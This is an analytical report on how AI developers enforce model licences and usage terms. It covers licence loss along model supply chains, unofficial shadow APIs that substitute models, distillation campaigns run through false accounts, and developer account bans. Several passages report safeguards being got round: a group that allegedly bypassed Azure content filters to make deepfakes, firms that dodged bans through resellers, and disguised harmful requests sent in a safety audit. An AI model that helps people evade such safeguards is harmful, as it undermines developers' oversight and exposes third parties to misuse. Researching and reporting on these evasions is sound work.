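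Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an older Gemma model on business letters and posts the result under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as people keep its notice. An app company downloads it and uses it to build a drafting tool, and a subscriber uses the tool to write fake bank alerts. The hobbyist has broken Google's terms by dropping the restrictions. On paper the company and the subscriber are bound too, because Google's terms apply "regardless of the source" of the copy and treat using the model as agreeing to them. But neither has seen the terms, which makes them hard to enforce as a contract.

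Hugging Face offers a partial remedy by letting developers require users to accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. Gorwa and Veale note that courts generally give more weight to explicit agreement than to terms that are only posted on a page. But the agreement binds only the person who downloads from that page. If the hobbyist's copy has no such requirement, the app company can download it without explicitly agreeing to the licence.

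### Google and Meta switch to plain licences

Two of the companies that made such terms common stopped using them for major releases in 2026. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), Gemma 4, released on 2 April, is the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 lets people use a model for any purpose and mainly asks those who pass it on to keep the licence text and notices. Google said it wanted people to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". This suggests that the old terms had put off some developers, presumably those who read them carefully.

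Meta followed on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that also uses Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), where he called the Llama licences "janky". In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology organisation OpenUK, said the new model has no commercial restrictions. Saini's summary describes Meta as trying to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If developers can choose among comparable open models, a company that attaches unwelcome terms may lose them.

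*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta has also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. The licence on those weights will show whether Meta extends the policy beyond Glimmer.

Older models keep their old terms, so restricted and unrestricted versions of Gemma are both in circulation. This can confuse even a careful deployer. NVIDIA's page for one Google model lists NVIDIA's own model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma list of prohibited uses. The terms also depend on how a deployer gets the model. Gemma 4 comes under Apache 2.0 when downloaded, but Google's API terms and prohibited-use policy apply when it is used through Google's API, according to a reply in Dawid_M's thread on Google's developer forum, *GEMMA API. Important question*.

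Under Apache 2.0, Google can no longer claim that a scammer has broken its licence, but fraud is still a crime. The change matters more for legal uses that Google used to forbid, such as sexual chatbots. How much Google gave up depends on how many people downstream were still receiving the old terms.

### From one model to the next

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the labels of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many labels name the parent model that was modified to make the new one. The child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of the 320,065 pairs compared, or about 48,000.

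Licence changes mostly ran towards open-source licences. Laufer and colleagues could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. The Gemma licence ranked first, with several Llama and RAIL licences close behind, and most of the licences near the bottom were open-source. Gemma's licence changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's terms let modifiers add conditions only if they don't conflict with Google's, so a modifier who replaces those terms with MIT has probably broken them. The researchers suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

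The 85% rate of unchanged labels covers all licences together. Permissive licences, which require little more than a notice, make up over 60% of reported licences on Hugging Face, so much of the stability may come from models that had no use restrictions to lose.

Some of the licence changes may also be accidental. A modified model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of modified models have one containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If software fills in the page, the new licence label may not reflect anyone's decision to drop a restriction.

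### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left them with 136,375 software projects.

They then compared licences along 362,424 links between a model and a project, and found a conflict in 35.5%. In 85% of the conflicts, a permissively licensed project used a model with a machine-learning licence, the category that includes RAIL and Llama. Only 0.4% of machine-learning licences carried over to the project.

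The 35.5% figure depends on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues built their own rules after finding that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has another licence. Under the rules from an EU licence-checking tool, which largely misses those terms, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%. Their stricter rules better fit the wording of licences like Gemma's.

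The team's later study also covers the data that went into each model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. It uses the term licence laundering for the loss or replacement of legal terms along a chain. One form gives a definite licence to something built on material with no declared licence, and 62.3% of the chains contained at least one item without a declared licence. The other form replaces one kind of licence with another, which the study measured on the remaining 87,639 chains. The table gives the share of labels that survived each step.

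| Kind of licence | From dataset to model | From model to application |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 65.4% | 86.4% |
| Machine-learning | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

The overall rate is high at the second step because most models in these chains have permissive labels, which usually stay permissive. Machine-learning licences, the ones with behavioural-use clauses, almost disappear at that step. The code-writing model StarCoder has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications in the study that used it and had a known licence dropped its label.

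The 4.2% survival rate is about ten times the earlier 0.4%, but the studies sampled differently. The later one covers only models that declare their training data, and its survival rates count only chains in which every item has a known licence. In both studies, more than 95% of machine-learning licence labels were gone by the time a model reached an application.

Copyleft licences require people who build on a work to release the result under the same terms. They survive the second step far better than machine-learning licences do. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have had decades of tools for checking copyleft terms, which suggests that obligations can persist downstream when software flags them. Part of the gap may be coincidence, though, because programmers often choose copyleft for their own code whatever model they use, while hardly anyone would choose a machine-learning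 licence for ordinary software.

Licence terms are probably lost more through neglect than through any wish to evade them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked models, datasets and applications with permissive licences, which require almost nothing. They found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. When a model did have the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of downstream applications kept the notice, although 74.2% of applications had complete licence documents of their own. Developers gain little by leaving out an Apache notice, so they seem to know how to license their own code but not to think of a model as having terms attached.

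### What a missing label shows

All four studies rely heavily on labels and standard licence files, so they can be wrong about a project's legal position. Hugging Face users choose the labels for models they upload and may choose wrongly. *Don't Trust the Label* treats a model labelled "other" as having no known licence, even if its page contains a custom one.

Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the 232,270 chains come from a small and unusually open group. Jewitt and colleagues say that these models may follow licences better or worse than the rest. But this selection can't be the main reason that so few machine-learning labels survive, because the 2025 study did not require models to declare their data and found even fewer. Both studies also exclude private code, so they don't show whether, for example, a bank that uses an open model internally keeps records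 of its licence.

Counting chains also gives some applications more weight than others. If a model declares 20 datasets, each application that uses it can appear in 20 chains. The StarCoder figure avoids this problem because it is a count of applications.

A more basic difficulty is that an application can omit a model's licence without breaching the licence. A typical project on GitHub contains code that fetches the weights from Hugging Face, but not the weights themselves. Google's terms define sharing as passing Gemma or a derivative to someone else, including as an online service, so publishing code that names the model arguably isn't sharing it. Whoever runs the code downloads the model from Hugging Face and can find the licence there. Gorwa and Veale show that users had to accept StarCoder's terms through a box on its page. Some people who ran the 314 applications may therefore have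 accepted the terms that the applications left out.

This defence fails for a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Its customers never visit the Hugging Face page, and under terms like Gemma's, the company has to pass on the restrictions to them.

The original licence terms still apply when a derivative model loses its licence label. A hobbyist who posts a Gemma derivative under the MIT licence can't grant rights that Google never gave, so an app company that relies on the MIT label may be in breach of Google's terms without knowing it.

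Leaving out a model's licence doesn't prove that an application uses the model in a forbidden way. StarCoder's licence prohibits uses such as surveillance, for example, but an application that omits the licence may only help students write Python. The studies measure whether the restrictions reach the next user, not what that user does with the model. Losing the restrictions probably matters most for honest deployers, who might have changed a product had they known about them, because a scammer who reads the licence is unlikely to stop.

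### Hosting platforms as enforcers

Hugging Face can remove a derivative from the place where most people would find it, which a developer can't do alone. As of August 2023, its content policy restricted anything that violated "an applicable License", as well as scams, harassment and sexual content involving minors. Gorwa and Veale studied how Hugging Face and two other platforms used such powers.

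In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for hate speech. He used it to run a bot that posted over 30,000 messages on the board, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it with one click. Staff eventually blocked all access, explaining that they had found no licence or access rule that would ensure others used the model only for research.

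In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. The model's creator had used an open voice-conversion project, and Hugging Face cited a clause in the project's licence that forbade political and religious activities. It published a redacted copy of the takedown request and, after journalists reported on the case, said that the rights holder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind it. Two years earlier, a Beijing industry association had asked GitHub to remove similar voice models because they broke Chinese law, and GitHub apparently left many of them available in Europe.

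The Xi case is the study's clearest example of a behavioural-use clause taking a derivative offline, and that derivative was probably satire. A platform that enforces any clause a developer writes will enforce bad clauses and have to interpret vague ones. For example, some RAIL licences forbid realistic depictions of people that aren't disclosed as synthetic, so a platform would have to decide whether a given pornographic image model is "realistic".

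The platforms' own rules also worked unevenly. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, software that produced fake nude images of women from ordinary photos, but several copycat versions were online in late 2023. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, promised human review of new images made with models that depicted real people, but seemed to rely on uploaders to tag those models. In 2024 it introduced storage that lets users keep models after the site has deleted them.

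Controlling who downloads a model can work better, though not reliably. For Llama 2, Meta gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses, and only people on the list could download the model there. Meta had limited the first LLaMA model to researchers, but somebody soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where no platform could take it down. Hugging Face's ordinary access forms were weaker still, because the company didn't verify the contact details people entered.

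By July 2026, Hugging Face and GitHub still had no system for tracking licences between them. Jewitt and colleagues reported that no tool followed a model's terms from Hugging Face into GitHub, and urged both companies to show upstream licences and warn users about conflicts. They advised rights holders to use contracts or controlled access rather than rely on labels. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have no behavioural-use clauses, so a platform can enforce only its own rules. A model that writes business letters would pass those rules, whatever a subscriber later did with it.

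### Why developers seldom enforce these licences

There are few public examples of developers enforcing behavioural-use clauses themselves. If Hugging Face's account is right, the request in the Xi case came from a small voice-software project rather than a company like Google or Meta.

Copyright owners have had more success. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that had circulated under an MIT label. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Courts can also enforce software licences. In 2023 a Milan court ruled that a company that broke the conditions of an open-source licence had lost its permission and was infringing copyright.

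These claimants usually had works that copyright clearly protects, and some could sue a defendant with money. A developer enforcing a behavioural-use clause would often be suing a hobbyist or an anonymous account over harm to a third party, and might first have to prove that copyright covers its weights.

A developer can't cut off a deployer that already has the weights. It can threaten to have the deployer's model removed from Hugging Face or to refuse it a licence for the next model, but it can't refuse a licence if it releases that model under Apache 2.0. Google can still order someone who misuses an older Gemma model to delete every copy, but it would have to find that person first and couldn't easily check that the copies were gone.

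## Resellers, unofficial access and the developers' own enforcement figures

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a deployer only if it can tell which deployer the traffic comes from. When a deployer buys access through an intermediary, often only the intermediary knows. Some intermediaries have the developer's permission. Others sell access without it, and some of those appear to sell a different model under a well-known model's name.

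### Who polices the authorised channels

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates official channels from unofficial ones by what the seller discloses. An official channel, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service or the aggregator OpenRouter, documents where its models come from, operates as a registered company, offers contracts and invoices, and sells only in regions the developer allows. A "shadow API" sells access on its own credentials, doesn't document its supply, and serves regions the developer doesn't allow.

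A well-documented seller can still lack permission, since it may not have the approval that OpenAI now requires for resale.

| Route | Who screens customers | Who sees the traffic | Who can suspend an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform, and the developer for models it reserves for approved partners | The platform, if the model's terms allow retention; usually not the developer | The platform; the developer can press it or withdraw the model |
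| Aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator, and whoever runs the model | The aggregator; the developer can refuse all its requests, or one user's if a code identifies that user |
| Shadow API | The seller, if anyone | The seller, and the developer only if the seller really uses its model | The seller; the developer can ban the seller's own accounts once it finds them |

On a cloud platform, the same company can examine a customer's traffic and close the customer's account. With an aggregator, one company knows who the customer is and another may hold the text of the traffic, so catching a scammer takes information from both.

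Unofficial sellers also operate through official channels. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that resellers held false accounts on cloud platforms as well as on its own API. Anthropic shares warning signs with the cloud providers but depends on them to act, because it can't close accounts on their platforms.

### An audit of shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues first looked for shadow APIs in the code published with papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers that came with code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to a shadow service. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, noted any new services those projects used, and repeated the search until it found no more. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences and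 journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

The team then audited three services, labelled A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. Between September and December 2025 it put the same questions to these services and to the developers' own APIs. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for 24 combinations.

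On maths and science questions, service E scored about 3 percentage points below the official APIs on average, H about 6 and A about 10. On medical and legal questions, all three fell 15 to 17 points short, mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of questions from a US medical exam correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each shadow service. A deployer that built a medical tool on Gemini through one of these services would have had a much worse product than Google's published results suggested.

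The answers still carried Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint, so the sellers were probably using the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to save money. All three fell to almost the same score, which suggests a common cause such as a shared supplier or default setting, but the audit couldn't establish one.

To test safety, the team sent disguised harmful requests and had another model score how harmful the answers were. Under one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67 to 0.68 through the shadow services. GPT-5-mini sometimes scored higher through a shadow service, such as 0.04 through service A compared with 0.02 through OpenAI, but that difference is too small to conclude much about risk. Gemini's lower scores aren't evidence of better safeguards, because a weakened model may write less useful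 answers to harmful requests.

### Whose model was it?

To check which model each service was running, the team asked it a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the closest match was not the advertised model. In four of those 11, it was another company's open-weight model. For example, Service H's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and cost 9% more than OpenAI charged for the real one.

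Four other mismatches look less like fraud, because the closest match was a newer or larger model from the right company. Services A and E sold Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their answers resembled those of the later Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer ordered, although service A charged about seven times the official price.

The method seems fairly reliable. On test services the team built with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 flags.

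But the fingerprinting method may misidentify the replacement model. The "GPT-5" on services A and E resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition maths. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored just 3% on the same test, so these sellers were probably running something stronger than GLM-4-9B. The substitution at service H is easier to believe, because its "GPT-4o-mini" also did much worse at maths.

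The researchers acknowledge that their results for three services don't describe the other 14. They also found all 17 through academic code, so commercial app companies may use different sellers.

### What a counterfeit costs the developer

A developer can be blamed for answers its model never wrote if a shadow service uses its name. Suppose the fraudster in the bank-alert example buys "GPT-5" from a seller that runs another model, and a journalist traces the messages to "GPT-5". OpenAI would have no logs to search and no account to close. Its usage policy wouldn't help, since the seller may never have signed up with OpenAI. Trademark or consumer-protection law would fit better, if anyone could identify the seller.

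Counterfeits also make misuse harder to trace, because they make it easier for a developer to deny responsibility. If its model did write the messages, the developer could suggest that they came from a fake, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

When a shadow service does use the real model, its account hides the customers using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Banning such an account cuts off every customer, including the honest ones, and each can go to another reseller.

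Developers' restrictions create some of this demand. Zhang and colleagues attribute the market to high prices, payment barriers and regional bans, and found that most of the papers' authors worked in places like China where access is restricted. They suggest that developers offer cheaper academic access, let co-authors in permitted regions run the queries, and provide a way to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The last option seems cheapest, and would also help deployers who don't know that their supplier is unofficial.

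### Distillation through false accounts

The largest breaches Anthropic has reported involve distillation, in which rivals train on Claude's answers. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to do this. In September it accused seven, including the original three. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

| Accused firm | February disclosure | September disclosure |
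|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

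The periods differ, so the table can't be used to rank the firms. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the reseller existed to collect training data. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also have been reselling popular models to make money.

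According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. This is the reverse of a shadow API, because customers got a frontier model under another developer's name. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, unknowingly sent internal code and passwords to Anthropic.

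Other American companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google cited a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In September, three US security agencies named six firms, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September disclosure.

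### How the accused replied

The firms have said little. None of the three accused in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After the September disclosure, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

Alibaba did not respond when Anthropic wrote to US senators about the company in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a response from a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

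China's foreign ministry dismissed the US agencies' advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures.

Anthropic objects both to the distillation and to the firms' use of false accounts to get around its terms and regional ban. Much of the defence concerns distillation itself, which is legal and common, and doesn't address the false accounts. xAI, an American developer, has also admitted to distillation.

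Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found independent evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (The Standard, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one published paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help build training data for an Alibaba model. The documents don't establish who ran which false accounts.

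To link the campaigns to particular firms, outsiders rely mainly on Anthropic, which says it matched account data to those firms and that industry partners corroborated some of the cases. Anthropic has interests at stake, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public and argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for US export controls on chips, which it already supported. The overlap with the government's list makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own information.

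### Why bans did not stop the distillers

Losing an account is a weak threat to someone who can easily get another, because the value of any one account (V in the compliance condition) is then close to zero. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. According to ASIS International, a congressional investigation found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American developers had tightened their controls.

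Technical safeguards may do more. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from its Fable model but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards protected Fable but shifted the collection to models with looser controls.

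### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and in December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139. In its amended complaint, filed in a federal court in Virginia, Microsoft (2025) alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into the computers running the service. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*, the defendants allegedly bypassed the content safeguards to produce celebrity deepfakes for payment.

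Microsoft's claims include racketeering, interference with its computers as property, and unlawful interference with its business. These claims don't require the defendants to have agreed to a usage policy or depend on copyright in a model's weights or outputs, so they avoid the main weaknesses that Henderson and Lemley found in developers' terms. For the same reason, the case is little guide to whether a court would enforce those terms against a paying customer.

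The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that, according to Microsoft, the seizure and the unsealing of the court papers led some members to blame one another. Others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

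Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the US and abroad. Winning damages from defendants in four jurisdictions would be hard, so the most useful immediate result was probably the seizure of the group's website, which was possible because the site was public and a court order could reach it.

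The customers whose credentials were stolen had done nothing forbidden, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's direct contracts make a customer responsible for all activity under its account. A developer that relied only on account records could mistake these victims for the people misusing the model.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The latest figure, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), is 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The table adds earlier totals from Anthropic's January 2026 edition of the same page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come second-hand from a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*.

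| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic may have caught a larger share of violators, or there may have been more of them. One violator can also have many accounts, so closing a single reseller network can add thousands of bans. In February Anthropic described one network with more than 20,000 false accounts.

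The share of successful appeals more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, although it may also have become more willing to overturn bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum count of its mistakes, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans. If the 11% success rate applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

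Many banned accounts may never have been used for anything harmful. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account in an unsupported country as one of the grounds for a ban, so the total can include a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay as well as a scammer. Google's enforcement is similarly mixed. Business Today reports that Google cut off subscribers who used its models through OpenClaw, an outside tool. A Google engineer cited malicious use and limited capacity, and acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

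### What the totals leave out

The number of bans can't show how much misuse a developer misses. Anthropic would ban 11.4 million accounts if 12 million broke the rules and it caught 95% of them, or if 114 million broke the rules and it caught 10%. An eightfold rise in bans therefore doesn't show that breaking the rules has become riskier.

Anthropic's counts of Alibaba's activity suggest that early totals can be far too low. In June it reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, its count for May to July was over 151 million. A surge after the letter can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the 37 days from 25 June to the end of July could have added at most about 111 million, bringing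 the total to about 140 million. Either the June count stopped well before the letter became public, or Anthropic missed exchanges that it later traced to Alibaba.

The totals also don't separate business customers from consumers, the distinction that matters most for licensing. Anthropic would have cut off 11,400 businesses in six months if one banned account in 1,000 belonged to a business, but 114 if it was one in 100,000. The totals don't show how often a business lost access because of something its own users did.

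Child-safety reports are more informative because they go to an outside body. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of child sexual exploitation. But Anthropic says its detection tools run on its own services, so the figure probably leaves out most of what happens on cloud platforms.

Developers also publish case studies of misuse. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and another in September 2026, which covers seven areas including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. They show what kinds of misuse can happen, and that Anthropic caught these cases, but not how often such misuse happens.

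A developer can miss a deceptive deployer even when it sees every message. In one case, a studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps whose users believed they were talking to people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play product. Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the promise that users would meet real people appeared in the studio's advertising.

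Anthropic once gave something closer to a rate. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more useful than a total because it shows how much harmless work was done alongside the dangerous kind, but it covers only institutions that Anthropic had identified.

A second, independent count would let outsiders estimate how many rule-breaking accounts a developer misses. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 accounts in a month, an outside investigator separately flags 500, and 200 appear on both lists. The developer has caught 40% of the investigator's accounts, so if that rate holds generally, about 2,500 accounts were breaking the rules. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations. The two lists have to be independent, but developers that share warning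 signs with one another and with cloud providers will tend to catch the same accounts.

With the developer's agreement, an auditor could also open test accounts, break the rules in controlled ways, and count how many violations the developer detects. This would directly measure the chance of detection on which the compliance condition depends. But it would cover only the kinds of misuse the auditor thought to imitate, and a test using only direct accounts would not show how often the developer detects violations by customers who buy through a reseller.

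## Conflicts between developers and commercial deployers

Developers don't name the companies included in their ban totals, but a few disputes with well-known deployers have become public. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off, or threatened to cut off, four companies that competed with them or had ties to a competitor. In November 2025, OpenAI suspended a toy maker over what its talking bear told testers. In 2023, OpenAI reportedly urged Microsoft, its largest investor, to delay a product, but Microsoft released it anyway.

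### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets users choose which model writes and edits their code. In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic then gave it less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to three Claude models. Other companies that hosted Claude could provide some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf stopped offering these models directly to free users, who could still use Claude with their own API key, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute at a quarter off its usual price.

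Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude by telling a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In its public explanation, Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of misuse. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had already announced the cut on X. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity and was disappointed by the decision and the short notice.

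The shortage reduced the revenue Anthropic would lose by cutting off Windsurf, because Anthropic could sell the same capacity to another customer. If, hypothetically, Windsurf would have paid $5 million and the next customer in line $4.8 million, dropping Windsurf would have cost Anthropic only $200,000. If Anthropic had had computers sitting idle, it would have lost the full $5 million.

Neither Anthropic nor Windsurf cited a contract clause. Anthropic's current standard terms let it end a contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, much longer than Windsurf got. Windsurf probably had a private agreement, and Anthropic may never have promised it a fixed amount of capacity.

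OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and on 14 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it would buy Windsurf instead. Two days later Windsurf said that all its paid users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was adding capacity from Amazon at the time, so the shortage may have eased. But access returned about six weeks after the cut and almost as soon as OpenAI's purchase fell through, which suggests that the prospective owner mattered more.

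### OpenAI loses Claude, August 2025

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to their internal tools to compare it with their own models on coding, creative writing and responses to dangerous requests. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using its coding tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched, and that this directly violated its terms. Those terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models.

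OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two companies disagreed more about the purpose of OpenAI's use of Claude than about the use itself. An engineer could send Claude the same hundred programming tasks to publish a comparison or to find weaknesses to fix in GPT-5. Even though Anthropic ran Claude on its own service, it could learn the purpose only from evidence beyond the requests. Anthropic didn't explain publicly how or when it found out, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted within days of learning about the use or had tolerated it for months.

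The exception for safety evaluations had practical value because a ban on all use by competitors would have excluded some of the outside testers best able to find faults in Claude. The two companies had tested each other's models for safety that summer, and they published the results later in August. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cut-off was unrelated to that work.

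### xAI loses Claude, January 2026

Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used Anthropic's Claude through the code editor Cursor. In January 2026 the journalist Kylie Robison published a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff why Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Wu wrote that Cursor had described this as a policy Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors. He expected productivity to fall, but thought the change would push xAI to develop its own coding tools.

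xAI seems to have lost its access to Claude through Cursor while Cursor's other customers kept theirs, which Anthropic couldn't easily have arranged without Cursor's cooperation. The most likely basis for the cutoff is Anthropic's ban on building competing products.

The ban probably inconvenienced xAI more than it limited its work. Its engineers could switch to other models in the same editor, and the company was already training its own. Wu's reply suggests that being cut off made xAI more eager to compete, which is a poor result if Anthropic wanted to change its rival's behaviour but matters little if it wanted to stop helping that rival.

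### Cursor and its new owner, August to December 2026

The next dispute concerned Cursor itself. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, according to Reuters (Shah and Kalia, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models.

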